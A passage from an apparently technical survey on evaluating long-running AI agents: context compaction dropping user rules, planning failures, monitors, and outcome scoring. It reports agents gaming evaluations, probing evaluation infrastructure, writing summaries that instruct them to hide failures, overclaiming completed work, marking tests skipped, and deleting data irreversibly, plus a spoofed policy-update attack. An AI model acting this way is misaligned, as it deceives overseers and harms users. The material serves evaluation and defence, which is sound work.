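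The kind of instruction explains part of the gap. The 81% includes descriptions of features, which usually survive. For instructions about how to work and what to leave alone, the figure from real sessions is about 64%, close to the result on ProgramBench.

Summaries also lose more rules when they compress the history more. In Chen's test, 88% of the rules survived when the summariser had a limit of 300 words, and 23% survived when the limit was 15. Wang, Zhang and colleagues kept the summaries at roughly the same length and varied the length of the history. At best, about 90% of the rules survived in summaries of 10,000-token histories, and the share fell steadily as the histories grew to 100,000 tokens.

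They also planted their rules in unrelated material. If a single sentence about email is followed by hundreds of turns about something else, a summariser could reasonably treat it as already dealt with. This can't be the whole explanation, because they also tested 126 requirements that were already part of real coding tasks, and no summariser kept more than 28.6% of those.

The model also matters, but its effect is hard to isolate. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98% of the rules, depending on the setting. Changing a rule's wording helped only somewhat. In one scenario, adding "This is an important constraint" to a rule raised its survival from 24% to 38% with the best open-weight summariser. These percentages are not a safe guide to other agents, because the model, harness and typical session length all affect the result.

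### False permissions and invented rules

Summaries can also add things that never happened. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) looked for summaries that gave the agent a permission or restriction with no basis in the record. In one case, a manager approved renaming a folder and later withdrew the approval. The summary mentioned only the approval, and the agent renamed the folder in two of four runs.

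Such errors were rare in the two small open-weight models Chu tested on new tasks. False permissions appeared in 0.1% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and invented restrictions in 1.2%. For gpt-oss-20b, the rates were 1.3% and 2.4%. The true rates may be higher, because a simple filter chose which summaries to examine closely. These rates are also per summary, so the risk to an agent grows each time it compacts. At a fixed rate of 1.3%, an agent that compacted 28 times would have about a 31% chance of writing at least one false permission.

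To find out whether these sentences affected behaviour, Chu restored each task to the moment of compaction and reran the rest with the false sentence replaced by harmless filler. Unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. Replacing a different sentence made no difference (25 runs), and agents with the full history took no unauthorised actions. Chu combined two sets of runs after seeing the results. A later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs, which could be due to chance.

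Invented restrictions mostly led agents to ask for approval they didn't need, and removing the restrictions from the summaries had no reliable effect on new tasks. Before writing the summary, many agents had already guessed that they needed approval, probably because of a vague line in the system prompt, "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced that line with a sentence saying that only the rules or the user's request could require approval. On new tasks, the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and agents still asked for approval about as often when they did need it.

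OpenAI has found stranger additions in summaries that models wrote during training. Willison (2026) quotes its report of a model that was updating software and ended its summary with new instructions to itself, including a statement that it was "freed from the roles and identities that bind other chatbots". OpenAI saw no change in the model's behaviour, and a later summary left the text out. A second OpenAI report, which Chu cites, is more worrying for anyone who relies on an agent's account of its work. During training, 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's contained instructions to hide failures or invent missing data. OpenAI says that better grading of the model's behaviour lowered the rate in later training.

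Memories that an agent stores between runs can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a customer tells the sales agent that their account always gets a 20% discount. If the agent stores this as "this account gets a 20% discount", it can't tell in a later run that the claim came only from the customer. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study in which stored memories kept a claim but lost the limits on its use in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each memory with how much authority its source had eliminated the unauthorised actions that resulted. In another study they cite, agents that kept adding memories without removing any did worse than agents with no memory once the facts had changed.

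### A test with a planted rule

A tester can check the sales agent for these failures by giving it a rule at the start that matters only at the end. The user asks for a third-quarter report for the regional managers and adds "don't email it to anyone until I've approved it". The agent then spends hours cleaning data, and the harness compacts the agent's context four times before the report is ready to send. The email tool records messages without sending them.

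The rule must not appear in any file or tool description, or the agent could find it again. It should also be a rule the agent wouldn't follow by default, so the tester needs some runs without it to check. And the tester should give the rule the way real users give instructions. Chen found that compaction raised violations by 50 points when the rule was in a user's message, but not at all when it was in a system prompt that the harness preserved.

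To force four compactions, it is better to make the task longer and keep the threshold the agent will have in real use. Setting a very low threshold also forces them, but it makes the test too easy because more rules survive compaction when the history is short.

After each run, one person checks whether the last summary still contains the rule in substance, without knowing how the run ended. Another checks whether the agent emailed the report. These results are invented, with 50 runs of each set-up:

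| Set-up | Runs with the rule in the context at the end | Runs with the report emailed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| No rule, long task, four compactions | 0 | 41 |
| Rule, short task | 50 | 0 |
| Rule, long task, no compaction | 50 | 3 |
| Rule, long task, four compactions | 19 | 27 |
| Rule pinned outside the summary, long task, four compactions | 50 | 4 |

The third row measures fading, since the rule was in the context throughout. Three violations in 50 runs may be no more than chance, and even the zero in the row above is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. (If the long task doesn't fit in the context window, the tester has to use a shorter one for this row.)

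Compaction did much more harm. Suppose that 25 of the 27 violations in the fourth row came from the 31 runs that had lost the rule (81% of those runs) and two came from the 19 that had kept it (11%). The agents that lost the rule behaved almost exactly like agents that had never received it.

Runs that lose the rule may also differ in other ways. For example, the agent may already have been preparing to send the report. The tester can check this by inserting the rule into the 31 summaries that lack it and rerunning the final stage from the same saved state. If violations nearly disappear, the missing rule was the cause. If they don't, the tester should check the rest of the summary for a false approval or a changed goal.

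### What pinning costs and leaves unsolved

Pinning means the harness keeps the rules in a separate list and adds them to the fresh context after every compaction. In Chen's main experiment, agents with pinned rules committed no violations in 189 runs. The pinned text came to about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. In a separate test, the agents completed 99% of the permitted actions, so pinning didn't make them overcautious.

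To find the rules, Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and add any rule it found to the list. It captured 90% to 95% of the planted rules and took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history. They then gave a model the compacted context and a choice between two actions, one of which broke the rule. It chose correctly about 54% of the time without the list, little better than guessing, and 93% to 96% with it. But the extractor can only find rules that users state, so it would miss a preference for formal writing that a user showed only by rejecting three drafts that were too informal.

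A pinned rule can still lose its influence on the agent, and a summary may contradict it. In one of Chu's tests, agents whose summaries contained a planted false approval took the forbidden action in 53 of 142 runs. Adding the true list of permissions after the summary only reduced this to 42. The summary therefore needs checking too, ideally before the agent continues from it.

Repeating rules too often may itself cause errors. When Serval repeated the ledger's rules before every step, all eight runs had made a mistake in spotting repeated codes within 25 steps. Pinning adds the rules much less often, only once per compaction, and Chen's agents still obeyed the relevant rule when it was one of 16. That may not hold for a list that grows for weeks.

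Rules also change. If the user approves the report, the harness has to verify the approval and remove the ban from the list. When Chen gave agents a message that falsely claimed to be a policy update from the operator, they broke pinned rules in 17% of runs. Adding a note that nothing in the conversation could override the rules lowered this only to 10%. Chen concludes that genuine changes need to reach the harness through a separate channel that text in the context cannot imitate.

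Another approach is to avoid summaries and never delete what the user wrote. In *Beyond Compaction*, Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) had the agent label each stretch of its work as exploration or action. When the context grew too long, ordinary software removed the oldest finished actions first, because their results were already on disk. With a limit of 80,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 worked through all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks in one session and solved 68.25% of them, compared with 68.40% in separate sessions. But each task was self-contained, so the agent had little need to remember earlier ones. With a limit of about 50,000 tokens, accuracy held up but tasks took up to twice as long, because the agent kept rereading files. The system protects only what users write and what was in the context at the start, so a rule that the agent reads later in a company document can still be deleted.

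## Testing what deeper plans do to an agent's failures

Suppose the user asks the sales agent to forecast fourth-quarter sales by region. The agent sets itself the subgoal of measuring how much each region grew between the second and third quarters, and assumes the same growth again. Every query it then runs is correct, but the forecast is far too low because the fourth quarter includes Christmas. The wrong subgoal made those queries useless. The agent should have measured how much sales rose between the third and fourth quarters of earlier years.

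The damage comes from a plan's depth, meaning how much its steps depend on earlier ones, rather than its length. The forecast may take only six steps, but nearly all of them depend on the choice of comparison.

A wrong subgoal also takes more work to undo the later the agent finds it. If the agent finds the mistake before calculating any growth rates, it only has to change a query. Once it has used the forecast to plan stock and staffing, it has to redo those plans too, and someone may already have ordered the stock. *DeepRewind* (2026) describes a research agent that records which claims, plans and draft passages depend on each decision, so that it can roll back only those if new evidence overturns the decision.

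### Planning errors and execution errors

A planning error is choosing the wrong steps, and an execution error is carrying out the right steps wrongly. Using summer growth to forecast Christmas sales is a planning error, while choosing the right comparison but putting the wrong year in the query is an execution error. To tell them apart, a reviewer can ask whether the plan would have worked if every step had been carried out correctly. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) points out that an agent can faithfully carry out a plan that doesn't suit the task, so checking that the agent followed its plan isn't enough.

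Some agents fail mostly at execution. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave web agents plans based on expert annotations for 104 tasks on live websites. The plans had only about three subgoals each, but gpt-5-nano completed just 36.4% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3%. About a third of gpt-5-nano's actions changed nothing on the page. All three are small models, so planning may account for a larger share of stronger models' failures.

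*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested planning separately from execution. Models either wrote a complete plan in advance or chose the next few actions from a partly finished log. GPT-4o got 19.5% of the complete plans right and 57.6% of the next actions. GPT-5 got 74.5% and 77.4%, and Gemini 3 Pro got 71.3% and 80.1%. The two tests used different tasks, so the gaps are only approximate, but the gap seems much smaller for the newer models.

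### How HORIZON makes tasks longer

Wang, Bai and colleagues built HORIZON, a benchmark released in April 2026, to find where and why agents break down as tasks grow. They describe a task with two numbers that don't depend on the agent. The intrinsic horizon, H\*, is the smallest number of useful actions that could complete the task. Finding and buying headphones for under $200 has an H\* of 8. Compositional depth, s, is the largest number of decision points on any path through the task. A fixed sequence has a depth of 1, and "if A holds, do B, otherwise do C, then merge the results" has a depth of 3.

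They extend tasks in two ways:

- **Depth extension** inserts steps that even a perfect agent could not skip, so H\*(s) = H\*(base) + Δ(s), where Δ grows with s. Each level might add one or two permission checks to an operating-system task, or two or three filters to a database query.
- **Breadth extension** combines s separate tasks, so H\*(s) = H₁\* + … + Hₛ\* + ε(s). The last term is the extra work of switching between tasks and checking that one hasn't upset another.

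The meaning of s differs between breadth and depth extension. Three unrelated tasks done in a fixed sequence count as s = 3 under breadth extension but have a compositional depth of 1. Wang, Bai and colleagues also appear to have extended each domain in only one way, so their curves cannot separate the effects of depth and breadth.

The study covers 3,132 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both released in 2025:

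| Domain | Extension | Runs | Success | Planning errors, share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Breadth | 767 | 24.1% | 74.9% |
| Operating system | Depth | 2,146 | 40.3% | 36.7% |
| Database | Described as depth in one place and breadth in another | 84 | 36.9% | 79.3% |
| Robot arms in simulation | Breadth | 135 | 42.2% | 94.9% |

Success fell sharply in every domain, but at different points. Web agents collapsed after very few extensions, while operating-system and database agents held up at moderate levels for longer. Wang, Bai and colleagues give exact figures by level only for the robot tasks:

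| Task length | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Second level | 40.7% | 25.9% |
| Third level | 25.9% | 11.1% |
| Fourth level | 7.4% | 3.7% |

Independent errors alone would not produce a drop this steep. At 92.6% per task, GPT-5-mini should complete four independent tasks 74% of the time and ten 46% of the time. But the robot agent wrote its entire plan before the arms moved, so it could not react to anything that went wrong. In one run, it tried to pick up a second cube while still holding the first. These results may therefore be weak evidence about agents that read the outcome of each action before choosing the next.

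In the web and operating-system domains, the way the researchers chose tasks may exaggerate the drop. They started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a baseline run, but solving a task once doesn't mean the agent can solve it reliably. If its true success rate on each of three such tasks is 80%, it will complete all three only 51% of the time. Its success rate would then appear to fall from 100% to 51%, even if combining the tasks made none of them harder.

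### Whether failures shift towards planning and memory

Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. Testing this requires the share of each type of failure at each depth, which they don't report, even in the appendices. They break failures down by domain, by model and by both together. The shortest tasks would also provide few failures to compare. The robot percentages are consistent with 27 runs per depth, which would mean that GPT-5-mini failed only two runs at the shortest depth.

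They sort failures into seven categories:

- missing a change in the environment
- misreading the instruction
- making a false assumption
- planning errors
- catastrophic forgetting, or ignoring an earlier rule that is still in the context
- memory limitation, or losing information from the context
- history error accumulation, or building on an earlier mistake

The planning category also includes "action" errors, such as a syntax error or a wrong command option, even when the plan was sound. These are execution errors in the sense used above. The robot agent only wrote plans, so it is not surprising that 94.9% of its failures counted as planning errors.

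The available breakdowns give the claim little support. Operating-system tasks, the clearest case of depth extension, had the smallest share of planning errors. Memory limitation accounted for 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures but 2.2% of Claude's, so its share depends heavily on the model. The conclusion also lists catastrophic forgetting as a dominant problem, but forgetting and false assumptions together made up only 2.5% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 4.4% of Claude's. History error accumulation appeared in 0.1% of operating-system failures and nowhere else. This is oddly rare for a study of compounding errors, probably because the labels recorded the immediate cause of each failure instead of its history.

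A language model assigned the labels. On 40 trajectories, its agreement with one human annotator had a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, compared with 0.61 between two humans. Forty trajectories across seven categories are too few to show whether the model labels the rarer categories well. Some appendix captions also attribute the same runs to GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, presumably by mistake. HORIZON has not yet shown that failures shift towards planning as tasks deepen, though they may well do so.

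### One task extended both ways

A tester can separate depth from breadth by extending the same task in two ways. The base task is to report the sales agent's third-quarter sales by region, which takes at least three actions. To add breadth, the tester also asks for unrelated totals for refunds, staff hours and website visits. To add depth, the tester asks for results that build on one another, starting with growth since last year, then a forecast, then a stock order. Each addition takes three more actions in either version, and the two versions use about the same tools and amount of text.

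The broad request names everything the agent has to do, while "work out how much stock to order" leaves it to find the intermediate steps. The tester therefore runs the deep task both with and without a list of subgoals. Suppose the agent gets each part right 95% of the time when it has correct inputs. These results are invented, with 100 runs of each set-up:

| Parts | Minimum actions | Predicted from single parts | Broad task | Deep task, subgoals listed | Deep task, only the final goal |
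|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| 2 | 6 | 90 | 91 | 89 | 84 |
| 3 | 9 | 86 | 85 | 82 | 68 |
| 4 | 12 | 81 | 80 | 76 | 52 |

The predicted success rate is 0.95 raised to the power of the number of parts. It is the same for both versions because one uncorrected mistake fails the run whether or not anything depends on it. Errors passing down the chain therefore can't by themselves make the curves differ, but they do affect how much of a failed run is usable. In the broad task, one wrong total leaves the other three usable, while in the deep task, a wrong first total makes all four results wrong.

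A gap between the curves means that the agent handles dependent work better or worse than separate work. Here, the difference between 80 and 76 could be chance, but the fall from 76 to 52 is too large to be. The agent can carry out the plan but often fails to find it, so giving it explicit subgoals should help. If the version with listed subgoals had also fallen to 52, the agent would be struggling to use its own earlier results, which the tester could check by supplying correct ones. If all the curves had fallen together, length would be a likelier cause than depth.

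The tester should also compare how often the agent gets the first total right in each version. A longer request may make even the first part harder, which would violate the prefix assumption.

### Early commitment to a poor plan

An agent that chooses one step at a time may commit to a plan before considering where it leads. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, using questions that an agent answers by following links through a graph of facts. Every question had a correct route. The researchers also identified traps (links that looked best at the first step but led away from the answer).

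| Method | Chose a trap at the first step | Recovered after the first error |
|---|---|---|
| Take the best-looking link | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Keep several routes open, ranked by how each step looks | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Simulate a few steps ahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% |

FLARE, the researchers' own method, simulates several routes, uses the outcomes to rescore the first move, takes only that move, and then simulates again. All the methods performed equally well when the researchers forced them to start with a correct link, so most of the difference came from the first choice.

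They also proved that choosing the action that looks best can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose action A looks better than action B, but only B leads to a reward. The agent picks A and gets nothing, however large the reward is. The proof shows how bad the outcome can be, but not how often it happens. It also assumes that the agent judges a step without considering its consequences, whereas a reasoning model may consider them before acting.

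The paper's results suggest that training can achieve much of what explicit simulation does. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, a plain ReAct agent succeeded 61.3% of the time, while an agent using FLARE succeeded 77.8% of the time. A model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before acting reached 77.4%. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o models, so the trap rates are not a guide to current agents. Simulation is also harder outside a test environment, since an agent can't send an email to see what happens and then take it back.

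Coding agents can edit a file before they have read enough of the project. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for this called ECLoop. A model first lists the evidence that each kind of edit needs, such as having read the other functions that call the one being changed. Ordinary software then compares the list with the agent's log and blocks any edit that lacks the evidence. After three refusals, it allows the edit and records what was missing.

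On 500 software repairs, ECLoop raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 56.2% to 68.0% and MiniMax-M2.5's from 75.8% to 80.6%. It also used fewer tokens, because agents wasted less work on unsupported edits. Asking the models to review and revise their finished patches instead lowered success by 1.4 to 1.8 points. In a test on 100 tasks, GPT-5-mini solved 68 with the full system but only 58 with a version that listed the missing evidence without blocking the edit.

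### When replanning and plan checks help

Writing a plan first helps only a little by itself. Sun and colleagues ran three models on τ²-bench, a customer-service test scored from 0 to 1. Each model acted directly, wrote a plan first, or revised that plan after criticism from Gemini 3 Pro:

| Model | No plan | Plan first | Plan revised after criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
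| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The criticism came from a stronger model, which also appears to have had reference information that the agents lacked, so an agent reviewing its own plan might gain less. In a separate test of six open-weight models, self-review guided by a list of common errors raised the share of correct complete plans by 13 to 29 points. The same kind of review never improved the choice of next actions. Models sometimes abandoned a good next step after reviewing it, and one model's accuracy fell by 17 points.

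Checks by ordinary software can help more than another round of model review. In *GAVEL* (2026), small Qwen3 models wrote long plans. When the errors were returned to the model for replanning, the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded 55.4% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter model 76.4%. When software repaired the errors it could and returned only the rest, the rates rose to 88.8% and 91.8%, with about half as many calls to the model.

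*From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (October 2026) adds some evidence from newer models. Its system for controlling physical equipment checks the plan early and replans after failures. The system succeeded 76.4% of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 81.4% with Qwen3.7-Plus and 87.9% with GPT-5. With every model, the full system did better than any version with a part removed or simplified.

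Replanning also gives an agent another attempt, which can make the new plan look better than it is. Aghzal and colleagues found that one round of replanning substantially improved success, even though the new plans were less similar to the human ones. The agents may have learned what would work from exploring the website, but they also had a second try. Replanning helps less when the remaining route is long. In PlanBench-XL, Liu, Lin and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 rarely completed the longest recovery routes.

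### What a monitor needs to know about the plan

The forecasting agent queries second-quarter sales, queries third-quarter sales and calculates growth. Each action looks sensible to a monitor that checks them separately. To catch the mistake, the monitor also needs the user's request for a Christmas-quarter forecast and the agent's plan to use summer growth. In a deeper plan, more correct-looking actions can come between the wrong choice and its first visible effect, so a monitor without the plan is less likely to connect the two.

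Rules about individual actions don't solve this because, as Xu and colleagues point out, an edit can break no rule and follow the required order of tools but still be premature. ECLoop can stop such an edit because it compares it with what the agent has read so far. But it can confirm only that the agent opened the right files, not that it understood them. A similar check on the sales agent would pass if the agent looked up last year's Christmas sales and then ignored them.

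Running the agent several times may not expose a bad plan either. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) notes that a confidently wrong agent can be as consistent across runs as a correct one. For example, ten forecasts based on summer growth would be similar to each other, but they would all be too low.

An agent that waits for an error message before replanning would also miss many chances to correct its plan. *GraphThink* (2026) tested a simulated household robot that replanned both after execution errors and after finishing each subtask. Success fell by 4.1 to 4.6 points without replanning after errors, and by 4.5 to 4.8 points without replanning after subtasks. The end of a subtask is therefore a useful time to check the plan, even if nothing has visibly gone wrong. For the sales agent, that means checking the choice of quarters before it calculates any growth rates, while a correction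 still takes only a new query.

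## Scoring more than the final outcome

A pass-or-fail score doesn't show whether an agent failed with no visible sign of trouble or passed after doing serious damage.

Rahman and colleagues classified 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs as silent failures. The share was higher in computer use (87.6%) than in software (70.7%). About half of the silent failures were runs without a marked mistake, which count as silent automatically. If those runs are excluded, about 72% of the remaining failed runs were still silent.

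In the opposite case, the disk-full run, an agent was building a software project when the terminal returned "No space left on device", so it deleted the largest directory it could find and finished the build. This destroyed the only copy of an experiment and weeks of computation, but the agent still passed because nothing in the test depended on the experiment.

Rahman and colleagues then audited all their runs for unsafe actions and found 65. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. The most common were overwritten files (19), deleted data (17) and destroyed databases (13). Step-by-step grading missed 54% of the unsafe actions, and the keyword scan missed 77%.

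The number of harmful passes is less certain. Between 3 and 14 solved runs (roughly 0.3% to 1.2%) included an irreversible destructive action, depending on which of two models judged the runs.

If a tool breaks, one agent may report the problem and another may invent the tool's output. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out that benchmarks grading only the final answer give both agents the same failing score.

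### Fabricated success and false reports

Some agents pass tests by cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for cheating in its own hacking tests, where a model has to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines outside the task and probed the evaluation software for the answer. One test was impossible because of a configuration error, and the model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure.

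AISI used a language model to flag these attempts to cheat, and it treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some. Asking the models could not replace the monitor, because they didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done. They said it was wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. More capable models did not cheat more often. The rates may not carry over to ordinary work, because a test that asks a model to break into things probably leads to more cheating than a task like writing a sales report.

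False reports are common in ordinary work too. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents said they had read with their logs. The study gave 12 models five review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, with defects planted in the files. All the files fitted in each model's context window. A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one line found only in that file.

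By this generous standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap.

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
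| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

The agents that admitted they had not checked every file missed the most defects. A score that counted only the defects found would therefore rank their honest reports last, although readers of those reports at least knew that someone still had to check the remaining files.

Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents led them to open more files. But when a review was still incomplete, the final report did not mention this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Smyth and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training may reward reports that look complete because a grader who sees only the report can't tell whether the review was finished. They deliberately made the jobs demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false reports, so agents may be more truthful about easier work.

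An agent's report can mislead by omission even when every statement in it is true. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a study of agents under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to add some items to a Spotify account and remove others. It made the additions, abandoned the removals after reading a warning notice, and reported only the additions. A checker has to compare the report with the original request to notice what is missing. In the same study, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported that it had deleted all the eligible emails when it had deleted none.

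In other cases the agent tests something narrower than what it reports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a stand-in for the real program. The test passed, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, though it had never tried starting the plugin with the program's actual services. Overstated success made up 69.3% of the unfaithful claims in that study.

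Agents' admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) checked coding agents' final reports against their logs and found nine that the logs contradicted, all of which claimed completion. The logs contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial work or failure, but with a sample this small, up to about 13% of such admissions could still be wrong.

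### Finished work that breaks the user's expectations

An agent can also do what the user asked in a way the user didn't want. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, October 2026) collected complaints of this kind from 163,487 posts in eight Reddit communities, excluding cases where the agent wasn't capable of the task. A language model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts and sorted them into 23 categories.

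The largest category was continuing without making progress (15.4%), followed by ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%), departing from the agreed plan (11.5%) and reporting actions the agent never took (10.3%). One user asked for advice on a document, and the agent started rewriting it. Another asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and the agent marked them to be skipped.

These percentages show what people post about, which isn't the same as what happens most. People are more likely to post about unusual or infuriating failures, and they can't post about ones they never noticed. Mittal and colleagues therefore showed written scenarios to 73 experienced users and asked whether they had experienced anything similar. The Reddit and survey rankings had almost no correlation (0.03).

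People's memories were also unreliable. Before seeing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 people could describe a specific failure. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, yet 13 of the 16 people who later read a scenario about it had experienced it. A company that relies on complaints to find its agent's failures will probably miss many of them.

The survey participants also tended to rate more serious kinds of failure as harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). This fits the disk-full run, but unfamiliarity may explain part of the correlation. People who had never experienced a failure rated it as both more serious and harder to notice than people who had. Each category also had only 14 to 17 raters.

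### Comparing the end state with what was allowed to change

A better score starts by checking everything the agent changed. The tester copies the files and databases before the run, compares the copy with their state afterwards, and checks every difference against a list of permitted changes. The run fails if a required change is missing or wrong, or if the agent made a change that wasn't permitted.

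*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 507 business tasks that checks the records an agent leaves behind, whatever route it took. In a refund task, for example, the right order must show the refund and no other customer's record may change. A run passes only if it satisfies every check. Many of the failed runs made valid changes and ended cleanly, so neither the agent's last message nor its list of successful tool calls would have revealed the failure.

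This comparison would have caught the deleted experiment even if no one had predicted that an agent might delete one. But the test machine has to contain something an agent could damage. An agent that wipes a directory in an empty sandbox does no damage, and the tester may never learn that it would do the same on a real server.

Most of the work is preparation, because someone has to list the permitted changes for each task and make the whole system resettable. The comparison also covers only the systems in the snapshot. It won't show that the agent read private records or emailed a report to an outsider unless the tester logs those actions too. It also doesn't check what the agent told the user. The final message is graded as well in only 30 of the 507 tasks, so in the rest an agent could do the work correctly, describe it wrongly, and still pass.

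### Checking intermediate states and the process

The tester can also check the state of the work during the run. For the sales agent, the tester could count the rows in `q3_orders` as soon as the table exists. A count of 10,000 instead of 9,600 would reveal the missing filter before anything else uses the table. These checks can also catch changes that the agent later reverses. If the agent gives itself access to the payroll database, copies the salaries and then removes the access, the permissions will look unchanged at the end of the run.

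Such a check can easily be too narrow. An agent that gets its regional totals in one correct query never creates `q3_orders` and shouldn't fail for that, so the check should apply only if the table exists. Few teams turn these checks into regular tests. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out that the products that record agents' trajectories are usually separate from the software developers use for testing, so a problem someone spots in a log rarely becomes an automatic check.

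Other rules concern how the agent should work, such as "confirm the customer's identity before issuing a refund". Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tested this on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark. They made four comparisons:

- what the tools returned, with what the agent told the customer
- the company's written policy, with what the agent said the policy was
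- the policy, with what the agent did
- the actions the agent claimed, with the actions in the log

A re-evaluation of τ-bench runs also checked whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and answered direct questions. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that τ-bench counted as successes broke at least one requirement, depending on the model and type of task. The three models, GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, completed between 18% and 58% of tasks in all four attempts. When all four attempts also had to be free of violations, they completed between 2% and 24%.

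GPT-5 was both the grader and one of the models tested. The researchers reviewed 131 of the cases by hand, which gives some protection against biased grading.

The number of violations depends heavily on which rules the tester includes. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 perfect-scoring runs (83%) on the related benchmark τ²-bench. However, one very common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which often didn't affect the outcome. Testers should report harmless violations like this separately from serious ones, such as skipping an identity check.

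Ordinary software needs little compute to check any rule about the order of an agent's actions. Checking whether the agent described the refund policy accurately requires a person or a language model to interpret what it wrote. If a model does this, somebody has to check the model's judgements.

### Running each task several times

A single run can't distinguish an agent that always completes a task from one that got lucky. The usual measure of dependability is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. *WRIT* (2026), which credits the measure to the makers of τ-bench, gives the estimator. If the agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, then

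pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

Suppose the sales agent succeeds in six of eight runs, and the tester wants to estimate the chance of four successes in a row. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs, and 15 of them contain only successes, so the estimate is 15/70, or about 0.21.

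A common shortcut is to raise the success rate to the fourth power, which gives 0.75⁴, or 0.32. This overestimates the score on average, because 0.75 is only an estimate from eight runs, and raising an estimate to a power magnifies high errors more than low ones. If the agent's true success rate is 0.75, the correct score is 0.32. The estimator averages 0.32 over many sets of eight runs, while the shortcut averages 0.39. The estimator is still very noisy for any one task. A seventh success would have raised it from 0.21 to 0.50, so the score is only useful when averaged over many tasks.

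Applying the shortcut to a whole benchmark is a much bigger mistake. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of all runs. Raising that rate to the 20th power would give an expected 0.03% of tasks completed in all 20 runs, but the actual figure was 47.5% because the model's failures were concentrated in particular tasks. Kimi-K3's overall success rate was not much lower, at 57.4%, but it completed only 17.6% of tasks in all 20 runs.

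*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) shows how much a single-run score can hide. These are some of its results for newer models:

| Model | One run | Four out of four | Eight out of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have the same success rate on a single run, but GLM-5.2 completes about a sixth of the tasks every time, while Kimi K3 has no task that it always completes. A user could therefore learn which tasks to give GLM-5.2.

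The right k depends on how the agent is used. If the sales agent writes a report every week, a quarter without a bad report takes 13 successes in a row. Estimating pass^13 takes at least 13 runs per task, and even eight runs cost eight times as much as one. Every run also has to start from the same saved state, or changes from one run will affect the next. On benchmarks that award partial credit, the results also depend on the pass mark. When *Claw-Eval* (2026) raised its pass mark from 0.75 to 0.90, the ranking of models by how often they passed a task in all three runs had a correlation of only 0.74 with the old ranking.

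### Reliability across model generations

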